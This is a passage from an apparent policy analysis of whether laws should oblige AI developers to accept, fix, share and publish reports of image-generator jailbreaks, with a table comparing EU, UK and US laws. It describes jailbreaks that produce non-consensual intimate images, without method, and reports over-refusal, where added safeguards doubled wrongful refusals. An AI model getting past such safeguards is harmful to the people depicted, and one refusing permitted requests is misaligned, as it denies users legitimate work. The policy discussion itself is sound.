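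The Grok scandal supports this argument for a duty to repair, since the company left an obvious flaw open for weeks. It gives only weak support for a duty to accept reports, because the company hardly needed a report to know about the flaw. Vergnolle doubts that adding new provisions is better than vigorously enforcing the existing ones. The first days of the EU ban give her some support, since nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still available in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). But it is too early to judge the ban from that, and sites built for abuse are unlikely to respond to the same rules as OpenAI or Google.

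Cost is the most practical objection. If a developer received 3,000 reports a month and spent 20 minutes on each, the work would take 1,000 hours a month, or about seven full-time staff. OpenAI could afford that but a five-person start-up couldn't, so a law would need an exemption for small companies or a shared body to sort their reports. An exemption would leave some risky products uncovered, since a small company can run a popular undressing site.

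Wider reporting also creates more chances for a leak. Security specialists raised this concern about the Cyber Resilience Act before the EU adopted it, because government agencies would hold details of unfixed flaws. A law on image jailbreaks could limit this risk by giving regulators only the product's name, the type of flaw and the jailbreak's success rate, and sending the prompt to affected developers. Competitors would still need enough detail to test their own systems, so warning them would carry some risk.

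A duty to fix every reported bypass could also lead companies to block whole subjects. The refusals that OpenAI added to its GPT-4o generator made it safer, but more than doubled wrongful refusals in one test. The EU's requirement of "reasonable and adequate" safeguards allows for that trade-off. Lawmakers could make companies publish their rates of both wrongful refusals and missed violations, so that a company couldn't present over-blocking as a success.

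Apart from the objection about cost, these objections are weak against a duty to acknowledge reports and tell finders the outcome. They are much stronger against a duty to publish technical details quickly. A duty to fix reported jailbreaks falls in between, because its effect on legitimate users depends on how strictly regulators define an adequate fix.

### The four duties by jurisdiction

| Law | Accept outside reports | Fix a known bypass | Warn other companies | Tell the public |
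|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act ban, since 2 December 2026 | No explicit duty, but developers must correct reported misuse | Yes, for CSAM and realistic intimate pictures of real people without consent | No | No, but the AI Office publishes its decisions |
| EU: AI Act rules for general-purpose models, since August 2025 | No; the voluntary code suggests channels | Only as part of reducing systemic risks | Only general information for companies that build on the model | No; serious incidents go to the AI Office |
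| EU: AI Act Article 73 | No | Only after a serious incident with a high-risk system | No | No |
| EU: Cyber Resilience Act, if it covers the product and the jailbreak | From December 2027 | From December 2027 | Makers of affected components, from December 2027 | Affected users since September 2026; the public after a fix, from December 2027 |
| EU: Digital Services Act | Reports of illegal content on platforms | Only as part of reducing a very large platform's risks | No | Annual risk reports, not individual flaws |
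| UK: Online Safety Act | Reports of illegal content on covered services | Only through proportionate measures against illegal content | No | No duty to publish individual flaws |
| US: Take It Down Act, platform duties since May 2026 | Removal requests from the person shown | No | No | No |
| California: SB 53, since January 2026 | No, but the state accepts public reports of critical incidents | No | No | No duty to publish individual jailbreaks |
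| New York: RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | No | No | No duty to publish individual jailbreaks |
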